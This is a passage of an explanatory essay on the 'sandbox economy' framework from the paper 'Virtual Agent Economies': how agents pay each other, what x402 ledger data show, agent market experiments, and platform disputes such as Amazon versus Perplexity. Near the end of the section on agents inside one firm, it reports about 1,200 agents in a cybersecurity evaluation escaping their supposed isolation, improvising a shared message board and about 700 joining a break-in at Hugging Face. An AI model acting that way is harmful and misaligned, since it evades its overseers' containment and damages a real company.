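# The Sandbox Framework in "Virtual Agent Economies": Origin and Permeability

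## The two axes and the four kinds of agent economy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on someone's behalf with little supervision. An agent with a budget can buy things, including from other agents. One current method is x402, a payment protocol named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three steps. The buying agent requests a resource, the seller's server replies with its payment terms, and the buyer repeats the request with a cryptographically signed payment attached. The payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, in this case the US dollar. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a banking example in which a risk-monitoring agent detects that some collateral has become volatile and asks a data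 agent for a live price feed. It checks that the seller is on its list of approved providers and that the fee is below its spending cap. It then pays, without anyone opening an account or visiting a checkout, and attaches the receipt to its report.

When many such dealings link up, they form an agent economy, a set of connected digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls all such economies "sandbox economies" and proposes sorting them by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody designed the economy or it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability is how far events inside it and events in the human economy can affect each other. The paper was posted on 12 September 2025 by seven researchers at Google DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Toronto, who state that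 the views are their own.

### Origin and permeability

An intentional agent economy is one that somebody builds on purpose, with rules that serve a goal such as safe experimentation. An emergent one forms as a side effect when firms and households adopt agents for their own reasons and those agents start dealing with each other. "Virtual Agent Economies" also uses "spontaneous" and "accidental" as synonyms for "emergent".

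Permeability is the extent to which developments in the agent economy and the world outside it can influence each other. "Virtual Agent Economies" is most concerned with outward influence. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off, and warns that a crash among agents could spread to the real economy in a similar way, which it calls contagion. Inward influence is equally part of the definition. For example, if an airline strike empties a resort, every agent bidding for rooms there should lower its bids within a minute.

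Permeability also comes in degrees. "Virtual Agent Economies" describes some economies as "relatively impermeable" and says that suitable guardrails can make a permeable economy relatively impermeable, though impermeability "may only ever be partial". The effect on the human economy also depends on how much of all economic activity passes through the agent markets. No single participant therefore controls permeability. One bank can refuse to deal with agents, but that does little if the other banks welcome them.

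Two answers to each question make four combinations. The combinations are the paper's; the entries in the table are illustrations.

| | Permeable | Impermeable, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Assistants pay hotels in dollars on the open web | Assistants trade favours in credits that no outsider accepts |
| Intentional | A designed marketplace allows limited exchange between credits and dollars | A simulation has invented hotels and invented guests |

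### One holiday booking in four economies

The illustrations start from a case in "Virtual Agent Economies" in which two personal assistants, A and B, try to book the same accommodation for the same date through a third agent, C. A's user cares about being near the beach, and B's user cares about public transport. Each assistant also knows what else its user has asked for, so it can judge how much this booking matters compared with those requests. If A gives way, B compensates A in a virtual agent currency, which A can spend later on a request that matters more to its user.

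Tomašev and colleagues do not assign this case to any of the four combinations, and it would not fit neatly into any of them. Somebody will sleep in a real room, but the compensation circulates only among agents. Small changes to the case would place it clearly in one combination or another.

Suppose there is no agent currency or common marketplace, and A and B pay hotels in dollars on the open web. This is an unplanned market, fully open to the human economy. If a fault makes a popular assistant overbid for rooms with sea views, the price also rises for people who book by telephone.

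Suppose a tourist board sets up a marketplace that admits only registered assistants, gives each user the same number of credits, and caps how many credits anyone can convert into dollars in a day. A bidding frenzy can still use up the credits, but the cap limits how much of the damage reaches bank accounts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a small real market of roughly this type. Anthropic, an AI company, had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without any human approving the terms, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. Anthropic limited the possible harm by choosing who could trade and how much each agent started with.

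If the hotels were invented, the market would be a simulation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built one with invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. Customers' agents searched, negotiated and paid, while other agents represented the businesses. The agents showed a severe bias towards the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a good one. This bias would cost diners money in a live market, but the simulation had no real customers to harm.

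The emergent and impermeable combination is the hardest to picture. An example would be assistants that repeatedly compete for the same rooms and, without instruction, start keeping a tally of who gave way last time. The tally would work as money among them, but no hotel would accept it. The nearest practical example is an experiment in Zhang and Shang's *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which put groups of six identical agents into closed worlds for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 a day plus a little for every call to its underlying model, and dropped out at zero. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three puzzles a day. They could send messages, vote and transfer energy, and nobody told them what economic strategy to follow. Across twelve worlds they made 86 transfers, some of them loans. Thirty-four went to agents that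 could not have covered the next day's loss, and 32 of those left the recipient with enough to cover it.

### Why the authors call it a sandbox

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully permeable, emergent sandbox would in practice be "functionally equivalent" to AI agents taking part in the existing economy. This matters because they expect an emergent and probably permeable economy. If that is just the ordinary economy with agents in it, giving it a special name needs some defence.

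"Virtual Agent Economies" gives three reasons for the name "sandbox". The name makes it possible to compare the default with alternatives, such as a designed and sealed economy for experiments. It also allows for unplanned barriers, such as practical difficulties in doing business between humans and AIs. And it "foreshadows" the intention that agents should operate safely.

The point about unplanned barriers is the strongest of these, since such barriers exist. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US card rate for online merchants of 2.9% plus 30 cents, with settlement commonly taking one to three business days. On a one-cent purchase, the 30-cent charge alone is thirty times the price, so agents that pay per request cannot use cards. Nobody set the fee to keep agents out, but it still lowers permeability. This effect may be temporary, since x402 offers agents a way around the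 fee.

The wish for a contrast is reasonable, though "agent economy" would have served just as well. The appeal to intentions is weak because it puts the hoped-for remedy into the name of the problem, and because readers already have firm ideas of what a sandbox is. The glossary entry *Sandbox* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the computing term as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from resources it has no permission to use. In regulation, a sandbox is a supervised trial. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, quotes the European Union's AI Act, under which an authority sets up a controlled framework where companies can develop and test an AI system for a limited time, in real-world conditions where appropriate. Both kinds of sandbox have a builder and a boundary, which an emergent, fully permeable sandbox lacks. Tomašev and colleagues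 add to the confusion by also using the regulatory sense when they recommend pilot programmes in "regulatory sandboxes".

"Virtual Agent Economies" uses "sandbox economy" to mean any agent economy, planned or unplanned, open or closed. The term is easy to misread, and Rohan Paul does so in *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. He writes that the paper suggests building a "sandbox economy", which he describes as a controlled space where agents can trade without harming the broader economy. He is right that the paper calls for deliberate design, and that an open market can spread instability while a closed one is less useful. But his reading doesn't fit the paper's central warning, which is about the "accidental emergence" of a sandbox economy, because a controlled space has to be built deliberately.

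*Virtual Agent Economies* adds to the confusion itself. Its conclusion argues for introducing "new steerable agent markets as sandbox economies", which sounds like a name for the remedy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the same authors and released that December, goes further. It uses "sandbox economies" for markets that people design, and defines a "permeable sandbox" as one in which every input and output channel is defined, monitored and gated. The September paper presents a highly permeable economy as the thing to worry about, while the December paper presents a permeable sandbox as the practical compromise, because full insulation would limit economic realism. It therefore matters which paper a quotation of the phrase comes from.

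### Where the definitions strain

Tomašev and colleagues say that impermeable sandbox economies are possible, and describe their boundaries as "hermetically sealing" agents off from the human economy. They later write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". These claims seem to conflict, but whether the later one is true depends on what has to cross the boundary. If permeability is about influence, the claim is close to a tautology, because a market that affects nothing outside itself can't benefit anyone outside. The claim is false if permeability is about transactions. Magentic Marketplace is useful because Microsoft's researchers learn from it how agents choose, even though no money or food leaves it.

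"Virtual Agent Economies" defines permeability in two ways. The introduction calls a boundary permeable if it lets outsiders interact and transact with the agent economy, while the fuller definition a few pages later mentions only influence. Anthropic's experiment shows how much the two can differ. The company ran its market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings, but honoured the deals from only one run, so no goods changed hands in the other three. Weaker models traded only in two of those three, and Anthropic needed these runs to find that a stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more on average for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. Anthropic published these figures, so runs without any real transactions can now influence anyone choosing an agent.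 In the honoured run, real goods changed hands, but presumably no price outside the office moved.

The same problem arises with the assistants that keep a tally of favours. No credit leaves their circle, so their economy counts as sealed under the transaction test, even though the tally determines which family gets the room by the beach.

For contagion, the relevant kind of permeability is whether influence can cross the boundary. Transactions matter because an authority can count, cap or stop them. A rule that blocks every payment between agents and outsiders would still let human traders watch prices in the agent market and copy them. Using a single word for both directions is also imprecise. A simulation that runs on live hotel prices lets influence in but not out, and "semi-permeable" would describe it poorly. "Virtual Agent Economies" offers no scale for such cases.

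Origin has a different weakness. It is a fact about the past, so strictly speaking no reform can change it. Tomašev and colleagues expect a market to arise without rules, and they want people to write rules for it. If people do, the market will still count as emergent, even though most of its important features will be intentional. It would be more useful to ask how many of a market's current rules somebody chose with the whole market in mind.

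Real cases are mixed in this way. Google's payment protocol for agents, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, relies on cryptographically signed "mandates", and more than 60 organisations helped develop it, including Mastercard and PayPal. One part of an economy can be carefully designed like this even if nobody designs the whole. Even in Zhang and Shang's worlds, where the agents came up with the bargains themselves, the trading depended heavily on the researchers' design. In a trial world without puzzles to solve, the agents exchanged 83 messages and made no transfers. The agents held elections in all twelve main worlds, but the winner assigned the puzzles in only half of them, and the system assigned them at random in the rest. Agents promised access to work and traded votes for it only where the winner had that power, because the researchers' rule made those bargains worthwhile.

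An economy can also become open without its designer intending it. *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom* gives the example of multiplayer online games whose virtual assets had value inside the game. Players began selling those assets to each other for real money, on eBay among other places. Some of the companies running the games discouraged the trade because they wanted to keep their worlds closed, and others tolerated it because they saw no way to stop it. These economies were intentional but their permeability was emergent, and the four boxes cannot record that combination.

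## Why the authors expect an unplanned and open agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues expect agent markets to open much as the online games did, through many separate decisions that no designer planned. They never set out their reasoning in one place, but it has four steps and depends mostly on the last.

### From useful agents to an open market

Tomašev and colleagues call agents "flexible" capital because the same kind of system can take on mental work in many industries and occupations. Most earlier inventions raised productivity in one narrow domain at a time, as the power loom did in weaving. A law firm and a hospital can both use an agent, so adoption doesn't have to wait for a separate invention in each trade.

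"Virtual Agent Economies" also cites shared protocols as a reason to expect an open agent economy. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different makers a common way to exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to outside tools and data. A firm that installs an agent for its own paperwork may therefore end up with one that can also deal with other firms' agents. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that wide adoption and these standards signal the "inevitable emergence of a new economic layer".

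Third, the authors claim that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless. Agents work for people who want rooms, medicines or spare parts, and the businesses that supply them mostly take ordinary money, so the agent economy will always have some contact with the human economy.

Finally, no single actor sets permeability, so lowering it means solving a collective action problem, in which each participant does better by acting one way although all would do better if everyone acted otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 1973 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, whose best-known example is the ice hockey helmet. Players left their helmets off to keep a small edge or to avoid looking timid, though many would have welcomed a rule that made everybody wear one.

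An invented example with ten wholesalers shows how this could work for agents. A wholesaler saves $100,000 a year by connecting its purchasing agent to an open agent market. Each connection also gives faults another path to spread along, which costs every one of the ten firms, connected or not, an expected $20,000 a year in disrupted supplies. A firm that connects therefore comes out $80,000 ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten connect, each bears $200,000 in expected costs and ends up $100,000 worse off than if none had. A firm that pulled out alone would be even worse off, because it would lose its saving and still bear $180,000 in expected costs from the other nine connections.

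The result depends on the size of the gain and the shared harm. If each connection cost every firm only $5,000, universal connection would leave each $50,000 better off, and there would be no problem to solve. Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate either amount.

### What they argue and what they assume

*Virtual Agent Economies* states in its introduction that it "proceeds from the assumption" that, without a change, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. The abstract is more confident, saying that the current trajectory points towards a "highly permeable" economy without mentioning an assumption. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake this premise for a finding.

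The claim about flexible capital has the best support. "Virtual Agent Economies" cites research on how many occupations language models could affect, along with efforts to use agents in fields from law to healthcare. The protocols also exist. But "inevitable" is only an assertion, and a later passage weakens it by acknowledging that large agent markets need reliable authentication and billing as well as communication standards.

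The point about value proves little, since one closely guarded exchange desk would provide all the contact it requires. The authors must rely on the collective action problem, which they cover in a few sentences, to show that the economy would be "highly permeable" rather than just have "some contact" with the human one. This problem explains why openness would be hard to reverse once firms want to connect, but the authors assume that firms will want to.

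The authors do not estimate how large the "vast" agent economy would be or when it would emerge. But they expect a large share of humanity to have personal assistants in the near future, and even more agents to operate independently of any individual.

Tomašev and colleagues also call permeability "the critical and controllable design variable", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no single actor controls it. The two claims are consistent only if "controllable" means that many parties can control it jointly, which they describe as a significant challenge.

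### The harms they attach to the default

The first concern is contagion, and the main precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Tomašev and colleagues cite four works for the view that automated trading set off the crash, but one of them, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), supports a narrower claim. It traces the selling pressure to one large automated programme in the market for E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders in that market did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. An earlier draft of the study concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash, but that their response to the selling had made prices more volatile.

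An algorithm did the initial selling in the 2010 flash crash, and the fast traders on whom the analogy relies made the crash worse but didn't start it. This arguably makes the warning more serious, because it means a crash among agents wouldn't need a rogue or broken agent. One big order and many agents behaving as usual might be enough. But the episode is weak evidence of contagion into the wider economy, because share prices regained most of the loss within the hour. It is a much better precedent for the speed of a crash than for lasting damage outside the market.

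Tomašev and colleagues next worry about what they call high-frequency negotiation. If better assistants get better deals, and assistants can bargain far more often than people can, small advantages add up. An advantage of one dollar per deal hardly matters to someone who bargains ten times a year, but it comes to $10,000 over ten thousand deals. The authors describe a feedback loop in which wealthier people buy better assistants, which then make them wealthier still. They also allow for a more favorable reading, in which the extra bargaining goes toward finding out what people want and reaching agreement.

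*Virtual Agent Economies* compares people with good agents to people with worse ones. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, instead compares customers with companies in a note that Cowen (2026) reproduced in *The economics of agents*. Companies already out-think their customers, for instance when they add overpriced insurance at the end of a booking, and Collison expects personal agents to make customers somewhat more rational. If every agent hunted for coupons, coupons would stop separating patient customers from hurried ones. People who forget to cancel subscriptions would stop subsidising those who remember. Collison is unsure who would gain overall. Agents could narrow the gap between customers and firms while also widening the gap among customers.

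Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of human work "perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable sandbox". Earlier automation mostly replaced routine tasks and reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. Agents that can reason and plan could also displace less routine work, such as accounting and software development, and the gains may go mainly to owners of capital and a small group of highly skilled people. This concern is serious but only loosely tied to permeability, because an accounting agent can replace an accountant without ever trading with another agent. Sealing off the agent markets would save that job only if it also kept firms from using agents internally.

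### The boundary between platforms

The wholesalers all gained by connecting, but a large online marketplace may not. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives a rival account that starts from this possibility. Ten researchers at Microsoft Research published it that May, four months before the DeepMind paper. It distinguishes "unscripted" from "unrestricted" dealings between agents. Dealings are unscripted when agents can raise any matter in ordinary language, without being limited to the fields of a web form, and unrestricted when any agent may deal with any other. Better technology can make dealings unscripted, but whether they are unrestricted depends on market structure and governance.

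Marketplaces such as Amazon and Expedia owe their position partly to standardising how buyers and sellers meet, and they charge referral fees for it. If a buyer's agent could find sellers and bargain with them directly, much of that service would lose its value. Rothschild and colleagues also expect that sites funded by advertising may resist visits from agents. A dominant platform therefore has good reason to shut out other companies' agents and offer its own. It can do this without a regulator's plan or an agreement among competitors.

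The result would be an "agentic walled garden", a platform whose owner decides which agents may deal with each other on it. In an early example from Rothschild and colleagues, Meta began offering free service agents to businesses on Facebook and Instagram in March 2025, but only users of Meta's own platforms could reach them. The owner of such a garden can filter out fraudulent agents or insure customers against an agent's mistakes, but can also extract large profits, as the owners of app stores do today.

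The alternative is an open "web of agents", in which assistants act like browsers and businesses' agents act like websites. Rothschild and colleagues see large benefits in it. For example, someone who stays with a mediocre tax preparer because explaining her finances again is tiresome could have her assistant explain them to ten others. The researchers do not predict which arrangement will win, but they say the open web would require companies and governments to agree on standards, and would need robust ways to establish trust among strangers' agents.

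The two papers disagree about which outcome takes a joint effort. Tomašev and colleagues expect the market to be open unless people work together to close it, whereas Rothschild and colleagues argue that a few firms can close it by themselves and that keeping it open takes the joint effort. Which view is right depends largely on how concentrated the market is. For example, ten similar wholesalers will tend to connect, while a marketplace that most buyers already visit can refuse to.

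The DeepMind paper is mainly about the boundary between agent markets and the human economy, while the Microsoft paper is about the boundaries between platforms. Distinguishing the two resolves much of the remaining disagreement. Meta's business agents operate on a closed platform, but they serve real businesses and customers, so the platform's boundary does little to insulate household budgets. Agents on an open web could in principle be insulated from the human economy if they settled their accounts in credits that no shop accepts.

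Tomašev and colleagues warn against "walled gardens" and recommend open standards so that agents can work across platforms. They also favour separate agent currencies because separation keeps trouble in one network from spreading to others. Walls between platforms might have a similar effect, so common standards could remove some of this protection along with the monopolies. The paper doesn't resolve this tension.

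Walled gardens also complicate the forecast of an unplanned economy, because each garden's owner deliberately sets its rules, though for profit and without regard to the economy as a whole.

### Amazon and the outside agents

The clearest evidence of what a large platform will do comes from Amazon. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon complained of covert access and security risks. According to *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Perplexity answered that Amazon objected because agents do not look at its advertisements. Perplexity is a party to the case, but the motive it alleges matches the one Rothschild and colleagues had described.

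A federal court in California barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal anti-hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the shopper's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions from them. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

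Amazon still had its terms of service, and ten days later it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture customers' login details, and bypasses the store's personalised pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also filed a new complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

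Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found in November that some retail sites accept shopping agents while others block them. Amazon's position on outside agents may also be a bargaining stance. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that month that the company might admit them if they gave customers a good experience, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026).

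Amazon alone decided to shut out a rival's agent, which fits Rothschild and colleagues' account better than the DeepMind forecast. The collective action argument still partly holds, because Amazon controls only its own store and Muse can shop elsewhere. But the more trade passes through a few platforms, the fewer companies have to agree before permeability falls. The August ruling favors permeability by denying platforms one legal claim against agents that run on a shopper's machine, though the contract claims could restore much of what Amazon lost.

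None of this protects much against the harms that Tomašev and colleagues describe. An error in Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, would reach real customers whether or not Amazon let Muse in.

### Agents that work inside one firm

Both papers assume that agents will deal with each other largely through markets. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), later work from Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that many agents will work inside a single giant firm. It starts from the old economic question of why one company doesn't employ everybody. A larger firm can divide work more finely, but each worker has to coordinate with more colleagues, and eventually the added coordination outweighs the gain.

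Their model gives every worker, human or AI, scores for skill at particular tasks and a separate score for coordination, *c*. Greater skill raises output per worker by the same proportion at every size of firm. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before output per worker starts to fall. In their worked example, the best size is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

The 1.75 reflects how much a firm gains by dividing up its work. The example's human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, which gives a best firm size of six. A score of 0.95 gives 34, and 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1, the limit on firm size disappears. Above 1, every added worker raises output per worker, and in a large enough market production concentrates in one giant AI firm. Smaller markets, where demand runs out sooner, can still support human and mixed firms.

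Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts, and they chose the formula partly to make the numbers concrete. But the mechanism matters for DeepMind's 2025 forecast. Agents inside one firm can pass work to each other without prices or contracts, so they would not form an agent economy in the sense of linked markets, though the firm could still do great damage outside its own operations.

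Today's agents seem well short of that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. They suggest poor coordination is one reason rapid gains in individual skill have changed the economy so little. But agents can coordinate unexpectedly. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated from one another, found a shared store of software and improvised a message board. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had planned this, and it reached a real company without involving a market.

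The model also describes two ways AI could take people's jobs. As AI gets better at tasks inside a mixed firm, the firm gradually sheds its human specialists. If AI gets better at coordinating, firms staffed only by AI can undercut firms staffed only by people. In the example, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when the coordination score reaches about 0.85, well before the giant firm appears. Imas expects AI's impact to show up in wages before employment or market structure. In the same example, AI that only matches the average person working alone cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1, while all fourteen people keep their jobs.

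## What measurements show about the forecast

*Virtual Agent Economies* claims that an agent economy is forming, that nobody is designing it, and that it will be open to the human economy. Much of the available data on these claims comes from x402, the stablecoin payment protocol, because its payments settle on blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read. Experimental markets add evidence on under what conditions agents trade and whether better agents get better deals.

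### Payments over x402

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that the protocol uses, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

In an x402 payment, the buyer only signs. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee, so the ledger lists the facilitator as the sender. The transfer isn't labelled as x402 either. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers that carried a particular authorisation record and came through one of 30 known facilitators, and they took the signer to be the payer. A looser rule that counted every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed such a payment would have given a total of $42.3 billion.

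One operator can also own thousands of wallets, so the researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and grouped wallets that drew on the same dedicated funder. They didn't count a shared exchange as a link, since exchanges fund the general public. They also grouped batches of addresses with the same improbable ending. They then sorted every payment by what they could prove about it from the ledger.

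| Type of payment | What the ledger proves | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed loop | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and payee belong to one linked cluster, which is not fully closed | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | No identified cluster contains both payer and payee | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

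Three wallets made almost all the self-payments, about 27 million, in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest operator, lnpay, ran a fleet of 337 wallets that made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the wallet that had funded the fleet.

This kind of traffic costs its operators almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, and the facilitators paid them. Public rankings list services by number of payments, so services benefit from a high count. Internal payments aren't necessarily fake, though. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could produce the same pattern while serving real demand, and the researchers make no claim about anyone's intentions. They compare such payments to a payment processor's internal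 ledger entries, which aren't counted as sales.

Trade between independent parties therefore lies between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is unattributed money that reached a service listed in the protocol's main catalogue, and the upper figure is all the money that can't be proved fictitious from the ledger. Over the 280 days, that averages between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The range is wide because the catalogue leaves out private services and the ledger cannot show whether a seller delivered anything.

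Fictitious and internal payments make up 85% of the count. The internal category relies most on judgement, but the combined share is still 72% if every cluster with only one kind of evidence against it is treated as legitimate. A statistical model also flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This estimate is much weaker, because the model was trained on labels from human annotators, who may mistake an honest automated buyer for a fake.

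### Whether an agent economy is forming

Some of the trade is clearly real. According to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, most of it involves tools for software developers. Firecrawl, for example, charges one cent per query to extract data from web pages. The companies selling these tools also take cards, but x402 lets a developer or an agent try a tool once without a subscription. a16z crypto is a venture firm that invests in cryptocurrency and would presumably welcome large numbers, so its remark that most circulating figures are "noise" deserves some weight.

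The timing of payments is consistent with this. Ling and colleagues scored payers on how strongly their activity followed a daily rhythm, with 0 meaning a constant rate all day. Customers of advertised services outside any known cluster had a median score of 0.79, compared with 0.08 for the fictitious payers. The real customers may mostly be people at work whose software pays for them.

Payments on Base show little sign of the linked markets in Tomašev and colleagues' definition of an agent economy. They mostly form separate stars, in which many wallets pay one hub and money rarely flows back. The forty largest hubs have almost no payers in common. Ordinary shops would produce a similar pattern, so it doesn't prove that the trade is fake. The ledger also doesn't show whether a wallet is run by an AI agent or a simple script. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address,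 but most participants don't, according to TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying?*.

Supply is also limited. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services on Base, but they had only 811 distinct payment recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

Press reports have the same counting problem. Bloomberg put agents' payments between 5 February and 7 March 2026 at $24 million, but Noah Levine of a16z cited an estimate of around $3 million for the same period, according to ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold*.

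Newer payment counts are higher, but they may not reflect real growth. *The Web4 Agent Economy* counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, using data collected on 3 August 2026. That is about 388,000 a day, compared with Ling and colleagues' average of 145,500 for January to June. However, the later study didn't filter out circular payments, and Ling and colleagues had found that a single payer and payee added roughly 395,000 payments a day when they became active on 9 June. The payments in the later study totaled only $639,049. It also counted 84,314 "sellers", five for every buyer, but it defined a seller as any address that received a payment.

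The means of payment exist and a small trade uses them, but the "vast" economy that "Virtual Agent Economies" forecasts has not appeared on x402. This doesn't refute the forecast, because it gives no date.

### What the payments say about origin and permeability

"Emergent" describes this market poorly. Ling and colleagues matched most of the largest swings in daily payments to operators starting or stopping campaigns. Payments also grew while the number of active payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, because payments per payer rose from 23 to 920. On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, the dominant facilitator, began charging a fee per payment, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Some fleets were shutting down around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

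"Intentional" doesn't fit either, because no one chose rules for the market as a whole. The forecast describes a market that grows as firms and households adopt useful agents, whereas much of this one grew because free payments and public rankings rewarded activity for its own sake. One could still call it emergent, because the operators acted separately and nobody planned the result, but the choice between "emergent" and "intentional" leaves out how heavily a few companies' decisions about fees and rankings shaped the market.

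"Permeability" is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to how open a channel is or to how much passes through it. x402 is very open by its rules, since it uses a dollar stablecoin and any seller can join. TRM Labs adds that no human approves each payment, and that controls built for human-sized payments miss these because they are so small and so numerous. Yet only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identifiable independent service in 280 days.

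Contagion depends on how much money flows between the agent market and the human economy, as well as on whether the channel between them is open. Because the channel is open, a larger agent market could affect the human economy. In June 2026, so little money moved through x402 that its complete failure would have had almost no effect beyond making some developers pay by card instead.

These measurements cover one protocol, x402, and mostly one blockchain, Base. They don't include purchases that an assistant makes by logging in to a shopper's Amazon account and paying with a saved card. Such purchases bring physical goods into people's homes, so they may matter more for permeability than anything on Base. They are also a different kind of activity, because the agent is buying from an ordinary web shop rather than trading with another agent.

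### When agents begin to trade

Blockchain data can't show whether agents would trade without such rewards, but Zhang and Shang's closed worlds offer some evidence. Agents transferred energy, which they needed to stay in the game, in ten of the twelve worlds with puzzles to solve, but not in the trial world without puzzles. Zhang and Shang conclude that the ability to send energy wasn't enough to start trade without productive work. That seems plausible, but it rests on a single world. All six agents there dropped out because they used up their allowance of calls to the underlying model. They still had energy left, so they had little reason to borrow more.

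Zhang and Shang ran twelve further worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models, changing one feature in each. In four of them, agents could still see and send energy, but running out no longer removed them. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in four matched worlds where running out did remove agents. Transfers that rescued an agent about to run out fell from 12 to none. In another four worlds, Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive but kept the consequences of running out, and rescues stayed about as common as before. The agents seem to have responded more to the consequences of running out than to the instruction to survive.

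The sample is even smaller than it looks, because the two GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 missing transfers. The DeepSeek worlds had hardly traded to begin with, so they had few transfers to lose.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about testing agents where nothing is at stake. Agents kept competing when energy became meaningless, and promises of access to puzzles rose from 9 to 36. A test with play money might therefore show how agents compete but not how they lend, and lending is one way an agent's failure can hurt others.

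Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated town modelled on part of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses and could set prices and wages. When the researchers raised the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but this outside shock hardly affected wages, and agents changed only 0.3% of menu prices. In another test, 20 agents each received 5,000 rupees, and after about 13 simulated days they still held 97% of the money.

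This leaves the risk of contagion uncertain, because the agents almost never used the tool for changing prices, and replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured. A short test could also make an agent economy look much more stable than it is. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was nearly the same as at the start (a correlation of 0.96), but in the only 26-week run the correlation fell to 0.75.

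### Whether better agents win better deals

Tomašev and colleagues base their concern about unequal bargaining on an experiment in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Nine language models negotiated the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the two sides had up to 30 rounds to agree.

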